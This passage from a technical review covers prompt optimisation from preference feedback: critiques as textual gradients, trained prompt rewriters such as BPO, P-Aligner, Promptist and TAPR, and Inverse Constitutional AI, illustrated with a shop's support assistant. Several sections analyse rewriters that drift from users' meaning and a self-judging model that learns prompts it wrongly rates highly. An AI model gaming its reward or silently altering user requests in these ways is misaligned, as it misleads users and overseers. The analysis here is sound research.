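| HoVer: checking claims against documents | 60.00 | 52.33 | 57.67 | 51.67 |
| PUPA: using an outside model without leaking private details | 90.90 | 91.85 | 85.66 | 94.47 |

Feedback Descent and GEPA each won four of the eight comparisons, with overall averages of 64.5 and 64.1. Feedback Descent was clearly better on HoVer with both models, while GEPA was almost nine points better on PUPA with GPT-4.1 mini. The table has no error bars, so the smaller differences are weak evidence that either method is better. Lee and colleagues claim only that a general method can compete with specialised ones, not that theirs is the best prompt optimiser.

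These comparisons came from labelled training examples rather than a judge, and the researchers chose the final prompt by its accuracy on a validation set. The results therefore show that the loop works when the comparisons are reliable, but not how well it would work with comparisons from the shop's employee or a model judge.

Producing the critiques also took more work than asking a judge for its reasons. On IFBench, a program sorted the training examples into four groups according to whether only the old prompt, only the new prompt, both or neither succeeded. A language model proposed about 20 explanations for each group, such as a type of request on which one prompt tends to fail. It then marked which examples fitted each explanation, and a statistical test removed explanations that didn't match a real difference in results.

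The optimiser model received patterns found across many examples, whereas an ordinary critique may describe a flaw that appeared by chance in a single reply. The filter was fairly lenient. Its significance test accepted a 10% risk of passing a wrong explanation by chance, so of 20 wrong explanations, up to about two would pass on average. The filter's other requirements, on the number of examples and the size of the difference, would remove some of these.

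### Do critiques act like gradients?

Ordinary training changes a model's weights using a *gradient*, which gives the direction of change that would improve the result fastest. Many papers on prompt optimisation call critiques "textual gradients". Some take the analogy quite literally. *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025) presents the textual gradient as following from the chain rule, the calculus rule for tracing an effect back through several steps. It accumulates gradients by joining critiques. *ToolGrad* (2025) uses the same term but cautions that these are not mathematical gradients.

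A critique can convey more information than a comparison, which has two possible results and so conveys at most one bit. If one of 1,000 possible edits would fix a prompt, finding it would take at least ten yes-or-no answers, even with perfectly chosen questions. Trying the edits one by one would take about 500 comparisons on average. A judge who has correctly identified the fault can name the right edit in a single critique.

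Lee and colleagues make this precise in an idealised setting. They treat prompts as points in a smooth space, with quality $r$ as the height of a hill. On average, each critique points in the direction of the true gradient, scaled by a factor $\alpha$, with random error of relative size $\sigma$. With a suitable step size, the expected gap between the current quality $r_t$ and the best possible quality $r^{*}$ shrinks at each step:

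$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^{*}-r_{t+1}\big]\;\le\;\left(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\cdot\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+\sigma^2}\right)\big(r^{*}-r_t\big).$$

Here $L$ limits how quickly the slope can change, and $\mu$ ensures that the hill doesn't become flat before the top. Suppose $\mu/L=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$. Critiques without random error ($\sigma=0$) shrink the gap by at least 10% per step and halve it within 7 steps. With $\sigma^2=3$, the guaranteed reduction is only 2.5% per step, and halving the gap may take up to 28 steps.

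The number of dimensions, meaning the independent ways a prompt can vary, does not appear in the formula, but it matters a great deal for blind search. On a simple round hill where height represents quality, a point within 1% of the hill's height from the top must lie within a tenth of the hill's radius from the centre. A random guess lands there 1% of the time in two dimensions but once in ten billion tries in ten dimensions.

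One problem with applying this result to prompts is that the theorem assumes critiques point towards improvement on average, which is the main thing that needs to be shown. If a judge always asks for longer replies, and length doesn't help, averaging many of its critiques won't remove this bias.

The advantage is also smaller if each critique covers only one aspect of the prompt, as "make it shorter" does, a case Lee and colleagues include in their appendix. If each critique covers one of ten dimensions, chosen at random, the guaranteed reduction in the example falls from 10% to 1% per step, and halving the gap may take 69 steps.

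The exponential bounds apply to random guessing and grid search. They don't apply to a search that keeps the winner and tries changes near it, because that search uses earlier results. On smooth problems, methods that only measure quality near the current point typically slow down roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. Critiques may still be much better than bare verdicts, but the theory doesn't show that they have an exponential advantage over the methods they would replace.

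Finally, a prompt's quality doesn't change smoothly as its text is edited. Edits have no obvious step size, and changing one word can matter more than rewriting a paragraph. Lee and colleagues accept most of this. They describe critiques as approximate and sometimes contradictory, and present the theorem as motivation rather than a guarantee for text.

### What experiments show about critiques

The best evidence that the content of critiques matters comes from an experiment in which Lee and colleagues used Feedback Descent to design molecules, written as text, that should bind to six proteins. They compared the full method with versions that removed or scrambled the critiques. Molecules scored higher if they had stronger predicted binding and were more drug-like.

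| What the optimiser model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Verdicts and critiques | 9.91 |
| Verdicts only | 8.17 |
| No feedback | 8.13 |
| Critiques shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

For comparison, 99.9% of the molecules in a database of 260,000 score below about 9.2, and 90% below about 7.9. Verdicts alone were hardly better than no feedback, and shuffled critiques seem to have been worse than none. However, the runs were noisy. Shuffling a quarter of the critiques did more damage than shuffling half on two of the three proteins tested.

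Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested the analogy between critiques and gradients on prompts and got a different result. If critiques work like gradients, critiques based on wrong answers should make a prompt worse. So in some runs they replaced the right answers with wrong ones before the model wrote its critiques. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for every role and tested it on expert-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators.

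The wrong answers did not significantly reduce accuracy on any of the three datasets. Leaving the answers out reduced it only on the logic puzzles. In the gradient-like procedure, the model criticises the answer, works out what this implies for the prompt and then edits the prompt. The team also tried replacing these steps with a single request for a better prompt. The longer procedure was significantly better only on the logic puzzles, and only when the search adopted each new prompt without testing it. On arithmetic, the single request may have been better, though the difference narrowly missed significance.

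Melcer and colleagues think the optimiser model mostly adds general advice, such as reasoning step by step, avoiding "unknown" as an answer or staying concise enough to fit the length limit. It can give this advice without knowing the right answer to any question. Consistent with this, asking a model to improve the prompt without showing it any examples raised accuracy on the science questions and the arithmetic. General advice doesn't explain everything, though, because feedback from examples gave some added benefit on the logic puzzles and the arithmetic.

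The statistical tests could have missed moderate harm from wrong answers. Conditions in which the search adopted each new prompt without testing it had 30 runs, which gave a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) but only about a 25% chance of detecting one half that size. Conditions in which the search tested new prompts first had five runs and a 12% chance of detecting even the large effect.

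Despite the few runs, one exploratory test found a just significant harm on arithmetic from wrong answers when the search also used them to choose between prompts. This suggests that reliable judgements may matter more for deciding which prompt to keep than for writing the next one, which would support SPO's use of the judge only for selection.

The PrefPO results on ambiguous pronouns show that right answers can matter for writing prompts too. With five labelled examples, rewrites hardly improved the prompt, but with 50 they added 0.107 to its accuracy on average. Melcer and colleagues gave the optimiser model three examples at a time. That may be too few to reveal a pattern in the mistakes, in which case the model can only give generic advice. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so this explanation is a guess.

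A similar explanation may apply to the molecule results. Those critiques included measured properties, docking results and similarities to known drugs, which the optimiser model could not have worked out reliably by itself. A capable model learns nothing new from a critique that only recommends reasoning step by step. On this view, the shop would gain most from critiques containing facts the optimiser model lacks, such as which refunds the shop gives.

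### Feedback on tasks with many steps

Critiques are especially useful when the target model works as an agent, taking several actions before it finishes. Suppose the shop's assistant has to look up the order, check the returns policy, issue a refund and write to the customer. An employee who compares two finished runs can say which ended better, but her choice doesn't show which step went wrong. If she writes that the losing run issued the refund before checking the policy, the optimiser model can change the relevant instruction.

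PROMST, introduced by Chen, Arkin and colleagues in *Prompt Optimization in Multi-Step Tasks* (2024), combines human feedback with a heuristic for choosing which prompts to try. Xiang and colleagues group it with methods in which people judge outputs directly or design rules that generate the feedback. In the shop, an employee could write a rule that flags any refund issued before the policy check, and a program could apply it to every run and report each mistake to the optimiser model.

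Xiang and colleagues object that relying on people in this way is slow and defeats the purpose of automating the search. That objection applies more to judging outputs one by one than to writing rules, because a rule can be reused on every new prompt. But rules only catch mistakes somebody has thought of. If an edit causes the assistant to refund the wrong order, and no rule covers that, the optimiser model will get no feedback about the mistake.

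## Training a model to rewrite prompts

Most of the searches described so far return one prompt for a whole task. The shop would send the same system prompt with every customer's message, whether the customer describes a missing table leg in detail or just writes "lamp broke, what now". A rewriter changes the message itself, and might turn those four words into "A customer's lamp has broken. Ask whether it arrived broken, and explain what to do in either case." The target model then answers the new version.

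Training changes only the rewriter's weights, so the shop can still rent the target model. After training, each new request needs one extra model call and no search.

A model can be trained to write one fixed prompt for a task, so it doesn't have to run on every request. *RLPE* (2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter model to do this after reading records of a target model's work on the task. On two of three benchmarks, its prompts beat those from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GEPA and TextGrad. A business could check such a prompt once and use it for months. A rewriter that runs on every request can adapt to each customer, but nobody checks its output before the target model answers.

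### How BPO works

Cheng, Liu and colleagues introduced BPO, an early rewriter of this kind, in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*. They trained it on public preference data originally collected for training model weights.

1. Collect examples, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. After filtering, four datasets supplied 14,395 examples. People made the choices in three of the datasets, and GPT-4 made them in the fourth, which supplied about a third of the examples.
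2. Describe the difference. ChatGPT reads the prompt and both responses and compares them for correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness.
3. Rewrite the prompt so that it would lead to responses like the preferred one. ChatGPT does this too, with instructions to keep all the original information and the user's meaning.
4. Train Llama-2-7B to produce the rewritten prompt from the original alone.

Suppose a customer asks "what's your returns policy". The preferred response gives the deadline, the cost of postage and the exceptions, while the rejected one gives only the deadline. ChatGPT might rewrite the question as "Explain the returns policy, including the deadline, who pays for postage and any exceptions." A rewriter trained on thousands of such examples learns which details people tend to want, so it can rewrite a new message without any responses to compare.

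The training loss is the usual one for imitating text:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P\big(p_t\mid x,\,p_{<t}\big),$$

where $x$ is the original prompt, $p_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or part of a word) of ChatGPT's rewrite, and $N$ is the rewrite's length. The loss falls as the rewriter gives ChatGPT's wording a higher probability.

Preferences therefore affect the rewriter only through ChatGPT's interpretation of them. The procedure never runs the rewritten prompts to check whether they lead to better responses. Its filters are simple rules that catch faults such as a wrong format.

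### What BPO gained

Cheng and colleagues compared responses to original and rewritten prompts on four test sets containing 732 requests in total. GPT-4 judged the pairs in random order.

| Target model | Rewritten prompt better | Tie | Original prompt better | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.1% | 13.8% | 32.2% | +22.0 |
| GPT-4 | 42.8% | 24.6% | 32.7% | +10.1 |
| Claude 2 | 49.0% | 10.9% | 40.1% | +8.8 |

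The last column is the share of wins minus the share of losses, which makes the gains look larger than an ordinary win rate would. If a tie counts as half a win, the rewritten prompts won 61% of comparisons using GPT-3.5 Turbo, 55% using GPT-4 and 54% using Claude 2. Claude 2's gain came mostly from two of the test sets. On the other two, which had 200 requests each, wins exceeded losses by only 2 and 3 percentage points.

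A second model judge, Claude v1.3, gave similar differences of 19.3, 9.2 and 7.1 points. No people judged these outputs. Many of BPO's rewrites add requests for explanations or extra detail, and model judges tend to favour long answers. GPT-4 was told to ignore length, but that may not have removed the bias.

These target models are now several generations old. In *P-Aligner*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested BPO with two newer ones by comparing their responses with GPT-4o's. On the same four test sets, GPT-4 Turbo beat GPT-4o on an average of 7% of requests without a rewriter and 22% with BPO. For Gemma-2-SimPO, an open model whose weights had already been trained on preferences, the average rose from 62% to 67%. BPO still helped both models, but it helped Gemma-2-SimPO, which was already doing well, much less.

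The preference data seems to matter, but the evidence doesn't isolate its effect. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite prompts without any feedback, its rewrites beat the originals by only 4.6 points, compared with 22.0 for BPO's. On one test set, they lost to the originals by 19 points. However, BPO was also trained on 14,000 examples, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had only an instruction. A fairer comparison would train the same 7B model on rewrites that ChatGPT produced without seeing the two responses.

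### When the rewrite changes the request

A rewriter can make a request easier to answer well by changing what the user asked for. Cheng and colleagues studied 500 of BPO's rewrites and published examples of its mistakes. One user asked for a short essay on the Second World War, and BPO asked for a detailed one covering causes, major battles and consequences. Cheng and colleagues traced this mistake to training examples whose preferred response had ignored a limit in the prompt. Another user wanted five facts about dolphins from a supplied text, but the rewrite left the text out. BPO also tended to alter passages that users wanted summarised.

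The shop could have the same problem. A customer writes, "My lamp arrived cracked and I need a new one by Saturday. Can you do that?" Suppose a judge gives the reply to each of two possible rewrites a score out of ten, first as an answer to the rewrite and then as an answer to the customer.

| Rewrite | Score as an answer to the rewrite | Score as an answer to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| "Explain how to replace a cracked lamp." | 9 | 4 |
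| "Say whether a replacement lamp can arrive by Saturday. If this is uncertain, say how the customer can find out." | 7 | 7 |

The reply to the first rewrite explains the steps perfectly but doesn't mention Saturday. The rewriter would learn to drop deadlines if it were trained on the scores in the middle column, and to keep them if it were trained on those in the last column.

The rewriter's objective should therefore be

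$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;p\sim\rho_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\;y\sim M(\cdot\mid p)}\big[u(x,y)\big],$$

where $\rho_\theta$ is the rewriter and $p$ is its version of the request $x$. The target model $M$ sees only $p$, but the utility $u(x,y)$ still depends on $x$. Replacing it with $u(p,y)$ would reward the rewriter for choosing easy questions. The same applies to testing, since a judge who sees only the rewrite can't notice that the deadline is missing.

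### Training on pairs of rewrites

Later methods run the target model on each rewrite during training and score the results. One way to use the scores is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse texts without a separate reward model. For a request $x$ with a better rewrite $p^+$ and a worse one $p^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(p^+\mid x)}{\rho_0(p^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(p^-\mid x)}{\rho_0(p^-\mid x)}\right),$$

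averaged over all pairs. Here $\rho_0$ is the rewriter before this training, and $\beta$ controls how far the new one may move away from it. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model again, with $\beta$ times the log of each ratio serving as the rewrite's utility. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. If $\beta=0.1$ and training makes the better rewrite ten times as likely and the worse one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49.

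In *Putting People in LLMs' Shoes*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a question rewriter this way, using the average probability of a rewrite's tokens instead of the probability of the whole text. For each question, Llama-3-8B wrote 100 rewrites and answered them all. A rewrite counted as better if its answer was at least as good as the answer to the original question on every measure and better on at least one, and as worse in the opposite case. On medical questions, the measures compared each answer with a list of facts that the original question called for, so changing the subject gave a rewrite no advantage.

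Training the rewriter needed little labelled data. The researchers could build about 20,000 pairs from 101 medical training questions, because each question had up to 10 good rewrites and 20 bad ones. The rewriter changed one patient's question, "How do I know if it's a canker sore versus herpes?", into one about how to distinguish the two by their symptoms and characteristics. The answer to the rewritten question included three of the six required facts, up from two, and no longer contradicted any of them.

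They then used the rewriter with GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one that had supplied the training answers.

| Answers from GPT-4o | Original question | Untrained rewriter | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical: share of required facts included | 0.517 | 0.526 | 0.625 |
| Medical: contradictions per answer (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| TruthfulQA: truthful and informative | 0.863 | 0.833 | 0.864 |
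| General requests: score from a reward model | 0.853 | 0.846 | 0.910 |

The trained rewriter clearly improved two of the four measures. The other two hardly changed. Contradictions fell from 14 to 12, and the medical test had only 50 questions. The untrained rewriter helped little and lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

A rewriter trained on one kind of question can also worsen answers to another. With Llama-3-8B as the target model, the rewriter trained on general requests lowered the TruthfulQA score from 0.740 to 0.716. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that performance across subjects is still limited.

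P-Aligner, the rewriter from Song and colleagues, chooses its training pairs through a longer search. GPT-4 first rewrites a request according to one of several written principles, such as adding background or improving the tone. Llama-3.1-8B gives three responses to the rewrite, and a reward model scores them. The search then picks a promising rewrite and applies another principle to it, for up to 20 steps. If $x_0$ is the user's original request and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the responses to rewrite $p$, the rewrite's score is

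$$r(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}R(x_0,y_j).$$

The reward model $R$ always receives the original request $x_0$ as input, however many steps the search has taken. The highest- and lowest-scoring rewrites of each request form a pair, and DPO trains a 3-billion-parameter rewriter on pairs from 10,000 requests. The rewriter takes about 0.1 seconds per request, compared with 5.3 seconds for the search, and performs about as well.

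P-Aligner raised GPT-4 Turbo's average win rate against GPT-4o to 58%, compared with 22% for BPO. Gemma-2-SimPO's win rate reached 77% with P-Aligner and 67% with BPO. When the researchers took the preferred rewrites from only the first two steps of the search, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate fell to 23%, about the same as with BPO.

A rise from 7% to 58% is suspiciously large. Rewriting a request gives GPT-4 Turbo little new knowledge, so much of the gain probably comes from longer or more polished responses. The paper's headline gain over BPO on GPT-4 Turbo is 28.35 points, but the gains on these four test sets average 35. The headline figure may also include ArenaHard, a set of harder requests, which would explain the difference if the gain there was only about one point. Song and colleagues report smaller improvements on ArenaHard and suggest that its requests are already clear and specific.

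### Reinforcement learning against a reward

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas in reinforcement learning the rewriter produces new rewrites throughout training and receives a reward based on how well each one worked. *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (Hao, Chi and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to train Promptist, a rewriter for image prompts, where users often don't know which words lead to attractive pictures. Promptist handles any request, unlike searches that use comparisons to choose one image prompt.

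Promptist is a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. It first learned to imitate 90,000 prompts written by experienced users, each paired with simpler versions of the same idea. PPO then trained it to maximise the average of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a(i_p)-a(i_x)+\min\big(20\,c(x,i_p)-5.6,\;0\big)\big]-\eta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(p\mid x)}{\rho_{\mathrm{SFT}}(p\mid x)}$$

over requests and rewrites. Here $i_p$ is an image from the rewrite and $i_x$ an image from the user's own words. The function $a$ predicts how attractive people would find an image, and $c$ measures how well the image matches the original request. The last term is a drift penalty like the one in RLHF, measured from the model after the imitation stage, $\rho_{\mathrm{SFT}}$.

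An image with a match of 0.28 or more has no relevance penalty. The penalty is 0.4 at a match of 0.26 and 1.6 at 0.20. An image that is one point more attractive but has a match of only 0.20 therefore loses 0.6 before the last term is counted. Once the match reaches 0.28, all further reward comes from making the image more attractive.

| Source of the prompt | Attractiveness | Match with the request |
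|---|---|---|
| User's own words | 5.47 | 0.28 |
| Experienced user | 5.87 | 0.26 |
| Promptist after imitation | 6.15 | 0.25 |
| Promptist after reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 0.26 |

The reinforcement learning stage helped more with unfamiliar requests. On ordinary image captions, which the imitation stage had not covered, it raised the gain in reward from 0.28 to 0.48. On prompts like those from the imitation stage, it raised the gain only from 0.29 to 0.36. Three human annotators generally preferred images from Promptist's rewrites to images from the users' own words, and preferred them by a smaller margin to images from experienced users' prompts.

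Later models for rewriting image prompts used different sources of reward. *NeuroPrompts* (2023) uses PickScore, a model that predicts which image a person would prefer. *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model both to rewrite the prompt and to judge the images. This removes the need for a separate judge, but the model can learn to write prompts for images that it wrongly rates highly.

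Methods also differ in which kind of drift they penalise. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) penalises changes in the rewriter's distribution to keep its prompts close to natural language. *RLHF* (2025), a survey, describes an objective that limits how far the final responses may drift. Neither penalty measures whether the rewrite preserves the user's meaning.

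For text, Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues (2026), in *TAPR*, used a training algorithm called GRPO. It samples several rewrites of the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward has two equally weighted parts:

$$R=T(y,y^*)+Q(p).$$

$T$ measures how well the response $y$ matches a known good answer $y^*$. $Q$ is a model judge's score for whether the rewrite keeps the original instruction's meaning and follows good prompting practice. In the main experiments, the rewriter improves a short task instruction such as "Answer the question", and the target model, Llama-3.1-8B, then uses the improved instruction for the whole dataset.

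Before training, the small rewriter Phi-4-mini could make a prompt much worse. It rewrote the instruction "SOLUTION", used for school arithmetic problems, as a request for a Python function that adds up even numbers, and accuracy fell from 82.4% to 11.9%. After training, it rewrote the instruction as a request for step-by-step working, and accuracy was 83.6%. Training therefore mostly undid damage the rewriter had caused. The remaining 1.2-point gain over the original prompt was measured on 1,000 problems in a single run and could be chance.

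On factual questions, accuracy rose from 56.3% with the original prompt to 59.2%. But Savolainen and colleagues found that the gains were inconsistent across tasks and still too small to justify the cost. They tested only small models that don't reason at length before answering, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

### Changes the reward doesn't catch

Scoring against the original request makes changes of meaning less likely but doesn't eliminate them. In one of the *TAPR* runs, the instruction "Summarize the text" became a request for a family-friendly joke, and the target model told jokes instead of summarising news articles. Both parts of the reward should have penalised this rewrite. When a rewriter sets the instruction for a whole dataset, one such mistake can spoil every output.

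Other changes score well because the measure doesn't cover the qualities they remove. Promptist rewrote "The roof is wet from the rain" by adding phrases such as "digital painting", "concept art" and "illustration". The image still shows a wet roof, so it can match the words of the request, but it is useless to someone who wanted a realistic photograph. Hao and colleagues note that the prompts used for imitation favour artwork over photographs because many of them contain artists' names.

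The reward can also favour giving more than the user asked for. When a user asked who the lead singer of Aerosmith was, BPO left the question unchanged and Gemma-2-SimPO answered in one sentence. P-Aligner rewrote the question as a request for "information on the lead vocalist", and the model added a paragraph about his voice and stage presence. Some users would welcome the extra detail.

Small additions can build up if the rewriter runs repeatedly. Cheng and colleagues applied BPO five times to a question about what would have happened if Alan Turing had not cracked the Enigma code. By the third pass, the open question had become a request for a detailed analysis of a longer war, increased casualties and the Holocaust. The judges evidently liked the additions, although no user had asked for them. Across the test set, the judges' scores rose for four passes and dipped slightly on the fifth.

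When a request is vague, even a careful judge may not know what the user meant. BPO rewrote "Open up a discussion about a given topic" as a request to discuss the future of artificial intelligence. A response on that subject fits the original wording, but the user may have been about to supply a different topic. Asking the user for the topic would be safer than guessing.

Some changes to a request's meaning are deliberate. For BPO's training, ChatGPT was instructed to make unsafe requests harmless, and the resulting rewriter turned a question about hot-wiring a car into one about car security. An operator may want this, but it overrides the user's request, so it would raise a safety score and lower a faithfulness score. The two need to be measured separately, because in a combined score, good behaviour on dangerous requests could offset unwanted changes to ordinary ones.

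The shop can reduce the risk by sending the target model both the customer's message and the rewrite, and instructing it to follow the customer's message if the two conflict. The Saturday deadline would then still reach the model.

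## Learning written principles, judge instructions and user profiles

Besides prompts that tell the target model how to do a task, preference data can produce text that describes the preferences themselves. After 200 comparisons, the shop might summarise its employee's choices in three lines: prefer replies that say what to do first, prefer shorter replies, and reject any reply that promises a delivery date the warehouse hasn't confirmed.

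The shop could add these lines to the assistant's system prompt or give them to a model judge as instructions for comparing new drafts. It could also store them as a profile of that employee, so the assistant drafts replies the way she likes.

### How Inverse Constitutional AI works

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model uses a list of written principles, called a constitution, to give feedback during training. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) works in reverse, starting from recorded choices and looking for a short constitution that lets a model reproduce them.

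Let $z_i$ be the reply that a person chose from the pair $(a_i,b_i)$, and let $J_c(a_i,b_i)$ be the reply that a model judge chooses when it has constitution $c$ in its prompt. The best constitution of at most $n$ principles is

$$c^{*}=\arg\max_{|c|\le n}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[J_c(a_i,b_i)=z_i\big].$$

This is the list under which the judge reproduces the largest share of the $N$ original choices. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so the method builds one in five steps.

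1. Propose. A language model reads one pair of replies and the person's choice, and suggests several principles that would explain it. If the employee chose a short reply with a link over a long one without, the model might suggest "prefer the shorter reply" and "prefer the reply with a link".
2. Group. A clustering algorithm puts principles with similar embeddings together, such as "prefer the shorter reply" and "choose the more concise answer".
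3. Deduplicate. The method keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. Test. A model applies each remaining principle to the recorded pairs. It answers that the principle favours the first reply, favours the second or isn't relevant.
5. Filter. The method drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices and those that apply to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of choices they got right minus the number they got wrong, and keeps the top $n$.

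The fourth and fifth steps matter most. When Findeis and colleagues left them out, agreement with the original choices fell on every dataset they tried. A model can generate a plausible reason for almost any single choice, so each reason has to be tested against other choices to see whether it reflects a real pattern.

### How well the principles reproduce people's choices

The main test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of replies, each judged by four people. Findeis and colleagues wrote each constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. GPT-4o with a constitution agreed with the people about as often as GPT-4o with a standard instruction to pick the better reply. Agreement had little room to improve because the model's training had already taught it preferences much like those of the people.

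The researchers then reversed every choice in the data, labelling the reply people had rejected as preferred. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of these reversed choices when given the standard instruction, and a constitution raised this to 66%. So 65 examples were enough to override much of the model's usual preferences. However, a judge that always chose the opposite of the standard one would have scored 73%. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so a weaker judge may fail to follow principles that contradict its training.

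The method can also uncover patterns that nobody intended. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles from two datasets, selected those that looked like biases and tested them on about 13,000 choices. Chatbot Arena contains choices by visitors to a public website, and PRISM contains choices by people from many countries, often on controversial topics. In the table, the first figure is how often a principle matched the person's choice when it applied, and the figure in brackets is the share of pairs it applied to.

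| The person chose the reply that | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| was overly long | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| used a numbered list | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
| put neutrality before information | 50% (2%) | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |

Long replies may also contain more of what people want, so these figures don't prove that people like padding. Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle can match someone's choices without being the reason for them.

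The ranking rule in the fifth step makes this problem worse because it favours principles that apply to many pairs. Among the 5,115 Chatbot Arena choices, the principle about length is right about 2,840 times and wrong about 2,130 times, a net score of roughly 700. A principle that applied to only a fifth of the pairs but was right 80% of the time would score about 610. A weak bias that applies almost everywhere can rank above a strong reason that applies only occasionally. For the shop, "prefer the longer reply" could rank above "reject unconfirmed delivery dates", since few replies mention a date.

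### The 2025 revision

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, ran the original method and found that many of the proposed principles were too specific to be useful. One favoured the reply that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. The later steps can only remove such a principle, not make it more general, and the random choice in the third step may keep it instead of a better one from the same group.

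In their first revision, they prompt the model for more general principles and keep the one closest to the centre of each group. The second also changes the model's input. For each pair of replies, they compute separate embeddings for content, style and sentiment, and take the difference between the chosen and rejected replies. Pairs with similar differences may have been decided for the same reason, so the model receives three such pairs together and proposes principles that explain all of them.

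Henneking and Beger measured how often a judge given each constitution reproduced unseen choices. For comparison, they gave the judge principles unrelated to the data, such as preferring cats to dogs.

| Test data | Unrelated principles | Original method | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rewritten to follow five known principles | 62.50% | 92.00% | 94.00% | 93.00% |
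| Pairs whose ratings differed by at least 2 points out of 5 | 46.95% | 71.20% | 73.80% | 76.20% |
| Unfiltered pairs about harmlessness | 56.60% | 60.65% | 60.55% | 60.75% |

The second revision helped on pairs where one reply was clearly better but made almost no difference on unfiltered data, where even the best constitution beat the unrelated principles by only about four points. The researchers note that people also struggle to infer the preferred reply in that dataset. The top row has only 50 test pairs, and the original method and the first revision differ there by just one pair.

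Knowing how strongly people preferred a reply also seems to help. When Henneking and Beger added the numerical ratings to the request for principles, the first revision's score on the filtered pairs rose from 73.8% to 76.8%.

They also tested whether principles that explain choices help a model write better replies, using two constitutions as prompts. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 90 requests with and without a constitution, and a GPT-4 judge compared the answers. With each constitution, the model won 46.7% of comparisons, with a standard error of 5.2 points. Its replies also became shorter. After adjusting for length, the win rates were 52.7% and 48.5%, so neither constitution had a clear effect.

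The search for a constitution selects principles by how well they agree with past choices, so it can select one that helps a judge but gives the writer no new guidance. For example, "Prefer the correct answer" helps a judge choose between replies, but correctness was presumably already a goal when the target model wrote them. The shop should therefore test its three lines separately as judge instructions and as part of the system prompt.

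### Why a list of principles doesn't settle a decision

Suppose the shop's judge has to choose between two replies about the cracked lamp. The first lists every step for getting a replacement and says the new lamp will arrive on Friday. The second is two sentences long and gives no date.

| Principle | Reply it favours | How often it matched the employee's past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the reply that lists the steps | First | 80% |
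| Prefer the shorter reply | Second | 65% |
| Reject unconfirmed delivery dates | Second | 60% |

The judge picks the second reply if it follows the majority of the principles, and the first if it follows the most accurate principle that applies. The shop has written down the employee's criteria but not how to resolve conflicts between them.

The number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of principles. If a reply favoured by every principle always wins, and the order of the replies doesn't matter, a rule only has to pick the winning side when the principles disagree. Three principles can disagree in three ways, with a different one in the minority each time, so there are $2^3=8$ possible rules. Ten principles can disagree in 511 ways, which gives $2^{511}$ possible rules, and more if some principles don't apply to every pair.

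Weights are one way to make the rule explicit. Let $v_j$ be 1 if principle $j$ favours the first reply, $-1$ if it favours the second and 0 if it doesn't apply. The judge then chooses the first reply if

$$\sum_j w_j v_j>0.$$

Equal weights give a majority vote. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 let the first applicable principle decide, because each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. Findeis and colleagues suggest learning such weights from data as an extension of their method. Fixed weights still can't express a rule such as "prefer the shorter reply unless the customer asked for instructions", because the importance of brevity depends on the message.

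In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much the missing rule matters. They ran Inverse Constitutional AI with six models on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and kept 30 principles from each run. They then applied each list in two ways, by having a model judge read the whole list and choose a reply, and by having a program count the principles' votes.

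On average, the judge and the majority vote chose the same reply in only 73% of cases. The judge matched the person's choice 64.5% of the time and the majority vote 60.7%. These averages imply that the judge was right about 57% of the time when the two disagreed. Whatever rule the judge was following was not stated in the constitution and was only slightly more accurate than the majority vote.

Clifford and colleagues also tried decision trees, which check one principle at a time and can in theory represent any rule. The trees did worst, at 58.0%, perhaps partly because they are an inefficient way to count votes. The researchers prove that an exact majority vote over $d$ principles, with $d$ odd, needs a tree with at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints. For 29 principles that is 16,384, whereas a rule that follows the first applicable principle needs only 59. A tree small enough to read or to fit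 reliably will therefore tend to use only a few of the principles.

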